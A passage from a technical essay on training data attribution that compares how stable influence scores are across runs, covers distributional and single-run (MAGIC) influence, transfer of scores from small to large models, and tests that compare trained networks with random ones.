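| Gradient dot products | 0.664 | 0.909 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| Representer points | 0.906 | 0.897 |

The actual influence of training examples in one run was almost unrelated to their influence in another, while their gradient dot products were largely consistent between runs. The gradient scores must therefore miss most of the effect that removing an example has on a particular network.

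To estimate how good a score could be in this setting, suppose that influence in each run is the sum of a common part and a part unrelated to other runs. The ordinary correlation between runs on the digits was 0.043, so the common part accounts for 4.3% of the variance. A perfect estimate of the common part would have a correlation of only 0.21 with influence in one run, but 0.90 with the average over 100 runs. The task is an extreme case, though, because the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, so removing one image out of 1,000 probably changed very little.

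Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether they could distinguish an example's influence from the noise. They used training sets of only 150 digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images so they could retrain with each image left out in turn. For each training set, they took five late checkpoints from each of ten runs. They computed a p-value for every pair of training and test images. A value below 0.05 means noise alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

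| What varied between runs | Average p-value, digits | Average p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch order only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

The starting parameters added more noise than the batch order, and larger networks were noisier. When only the batch order varied, the average p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for the two-layer convolutional network to 0.786 for a vision transformer. Some pairs had a consistent influence in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

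A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 even if removing an image had no effect, so the value of 0.692 needs explaining. Networks were trained with and without each image from the same starts, but the test compares every network in one group with every network in the other. It therefore counts differences between starts as noise, even though these cancel when we compare two networks from the same start. The result shows that average influence is hard to detect, but a single image could still affect a given run.

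On the digits, with varying starts, no gradient method's average scores correlated with average leave-one-out influence. They did correlate with the effect of one additional training step, as the first-order rule would suggest. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain failures like this more favorably, describing leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the average so little that even a good score would look bad against such noisy reference values.

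### Influence on the whole range of outcomes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a definition of influence that treats the randomness as part of the answer. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and the influence of p is the difference between the distributions with and without p. There are several ways to measure that difference:

- **Mean influence** is the change in the average output. The LDS tests this one.
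- **Variance influence** is the change in how much the outputs vary between runs.
- **Wasserstein influence** is how far the outputs would have to move, in total, to turn one distribution into the other.

In the example with four runs, p has a mean influence of zero, but removing it raises the variance from 0 to 4. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. The training point with the largest Wasserstein influence was not the one with the largest mean influence. Removing it moved the average only modestly but made the networks disagree much more. On MNIST, they found images whose removal was predicted to change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

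To make such predictions, they train many networks, estimate how removing p would shift each one, and compare the two sets of outputs. Averaging scores over random networks loses this information because positive and negative shifts cancel. For very wide networks, one could still calculate variance influence before training. With a fixed kernel, the variation between runs doesn't depend on the labels, so a photograph would have the same effect on the variance whether its label was right or wrong, even though its mean influence would differ.

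### Predicting one particular run

MAGIC predicts how one specific model would have changed if its training data had been different. It fixes the starting parameters and the batch order, so the same data always produces the same network and the variance term in the error disappears. It then works backward through every training step and calculates exactly how the final output depends on the weight of each example.

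For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with a random 1% of the training images removed, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, while the best existing method reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, an open language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. So the part of influence that differs between runs is predictable, but predicting it requires the whole path of training, and an untrained network provides only the first point on that path.

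Single-run scores also contain more information than average scores. Averaging perfect scores for many runs would give perfect average scores, but nobody could recover each run's scores from the average.

For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this compute by estimating the influences on many test examples from a small number of backward passes. MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects. One way to get this is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

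### Agreement between small and large models

Two networks of different sizes can't have the same starting parameters, so if training data affects them similarly, the cause must be something they do share, such as the data or the general design.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia and several automatically selected collections, and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times more compute. The losses of models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, still correlated highly on four test sets but more weakly on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

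Some of the small models did no better than guessing on multiple-choice tests, yet their losses followed those of the large model. Although this sounds close to the result for untrained networks, these models had been trained, and a model's loss can reflect its training data before its answers improve. Ten whole datasets are also much easier to compare than thousands of single examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores for single examples from ResNet image classifiers of different widths, then used the scores to predict the outputs of the widest network. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller.

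Changing a model's depth can matter more than changing its width. Zhang and colleagues attributed the outputs of a six-layer transformer that generates music. TRAK scores from that model had an LDS of 0.458. Scores from a three-layer version had an LDS of 0.448, but those from a nine-layer version had only 0.287. When the target was GPT-2, scores from a version with two thirds of the parameters were almost as good as those from GPT-2 itself (0.165 against 0.169), and scores from a version with 3% of the parameters had an LDS of 0.104.

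Some influence is therefore common to many networks, and random networks could not detect it otherwise. But these trained networks, like the substitutes for ResNet-9, may agree only because they learned the same features.

### Traces of the random start

A trained model also retains traces of its starting parameters. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences to untrained transformers. A small GPT-2-type model predicted one token 58.5 times as often as expected by chance, and a model with a different random start predicted a different token most often. Small Llama-2-type models had much weaker biases.

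The cause is related to how random ReLU layers make all inputs look more alike. Nonlinearities that treat positive and negative values differently push unrelated inputs toward one common direction, which depends on the random initialization. Attention strengthens the effect because averaging over many tokens cancels their differences but not what they share. In a 12-layer model, the final activations for unrelated sequences had an average cosine similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.25 without attention.

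Li and colleagues then trained four models from different starting weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text. Each trained model's responses to random inputs correlated only weakly with those of its own untrained version, but the correlation was enough to match the two. The p-values for all four matches were below 0.003. In four comparisons between a trained model and the wrong untrained version, the lowest p-value was 0.035, although all the models had trained on the same data in the same order.

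So an untrained network carries some information about the particular model it becomes. If the same were true of influence, gradients from a run's own starting parameters would predict that run better than gradients from other random starts, and averaging over starts would discard useful information. But the fingerprint is faint, and it concerns responses to random inputs, not the effects of training examples. A direct test would fix the start and batch order, as MAGIC does, retrain on many subsets, and compare how well scores from that start and scores from other starts predict the results.

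The common direction makes activations similar for every pair of inputs, so gradient dot products in the last layer depend less on the inputs and more on the residuals. Averaging scores over random initializations doesn't reduce this effect, because every network has a common direction, even though it differs between networks. TRAK's inverse matrix reduces the effect by discounting that direction.

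### When agreement with a random network is a fault

In research on explanations, agreement with a random network usually counts as a defect. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa et al., 2021) studies methods that explain a prediction by pointing to similar training examples. One of its tests compares the explanations from a trained model and a model with random parameters. If the two are nearly the same, the method fails, because its explanation can't depend on what the model has learned.

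This demand is reasonable when the question is about one model. Suppose two networks have the same design and training data, but only one mislabels a photograph of a cat as "dog". A score that doesn't depend on the parameters gives both networks the same list of influential images, so it can't explain why only one made the mistake.

But the test can also fail a method that gives the right answer. In the earlier example with two training points, A and B, the untrained network's scores exactly matched the effects of retraining. The test assumes that influence depends on what the network learns, but in that example influence depended only on the starting kernel and the labels.

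Passing the test also proves little, because noise is enough to pass it. Influence functions from two trained networks had a rank correlation of 0.014 in the digit experiment, so they would probably differ just as much from the scores of a random network. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also consider the existing tests potentially misleading, and they judged methods by whether the scores could identify training examples that an attacker had altered. The most stable methods, including gradient dot products and representer points, did worst. Averaging over several trained models improved all the methods, and averaged TracIn scores did best. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn against scores that are more stable than the influence they estimate. When the starting weights varied, cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, while actual influence had 0.331.

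Someone choosing data before the first training run has no trained model to explain. For them, it helps if scores from a random network agree with scores from a trained one, because the scores they can compute at the start are then about as good as those that would require training. But the two sets could agree because both reflect pixels and labels, so agreement is useful only if the scores also predict how retrained networks behave.

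A more informative test would predict the outputs of retrained networks from both sets of scores together. If adding the trained network's scores to the random network's didn't improve the predictions, what the network learned would have contributed nothing to the attribution of average behavior. To learn whether it contributed to the attribution of one model, we would have to repeat the test with the initial weights and batch order fixed.
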